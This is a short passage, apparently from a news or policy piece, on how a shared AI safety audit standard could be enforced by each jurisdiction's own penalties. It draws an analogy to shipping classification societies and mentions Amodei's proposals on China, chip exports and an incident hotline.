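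Government penalties, like copyright, apply only within the jurisdiction that sets them. In shipping, classification societies share technical standards across countries, and each port uses its own power to detain ships that don't meet them. AI developers' auditors could similarly work to one standard while the EU, California and others each punished breaches under their own laws. A developer that breached the standard would then face a penalty in every market where it sold, even without a treaty on AI safety.

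A developer that sells mainly at home, under a government that doesn't punish breaches, would escape enforcement. American companies worry about China in this respect. The third step of Amodei's plan is talks with Beijing, alongside continued limits on chip exports. He also welcomes a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, though it doesn't require either to inspect anyone.
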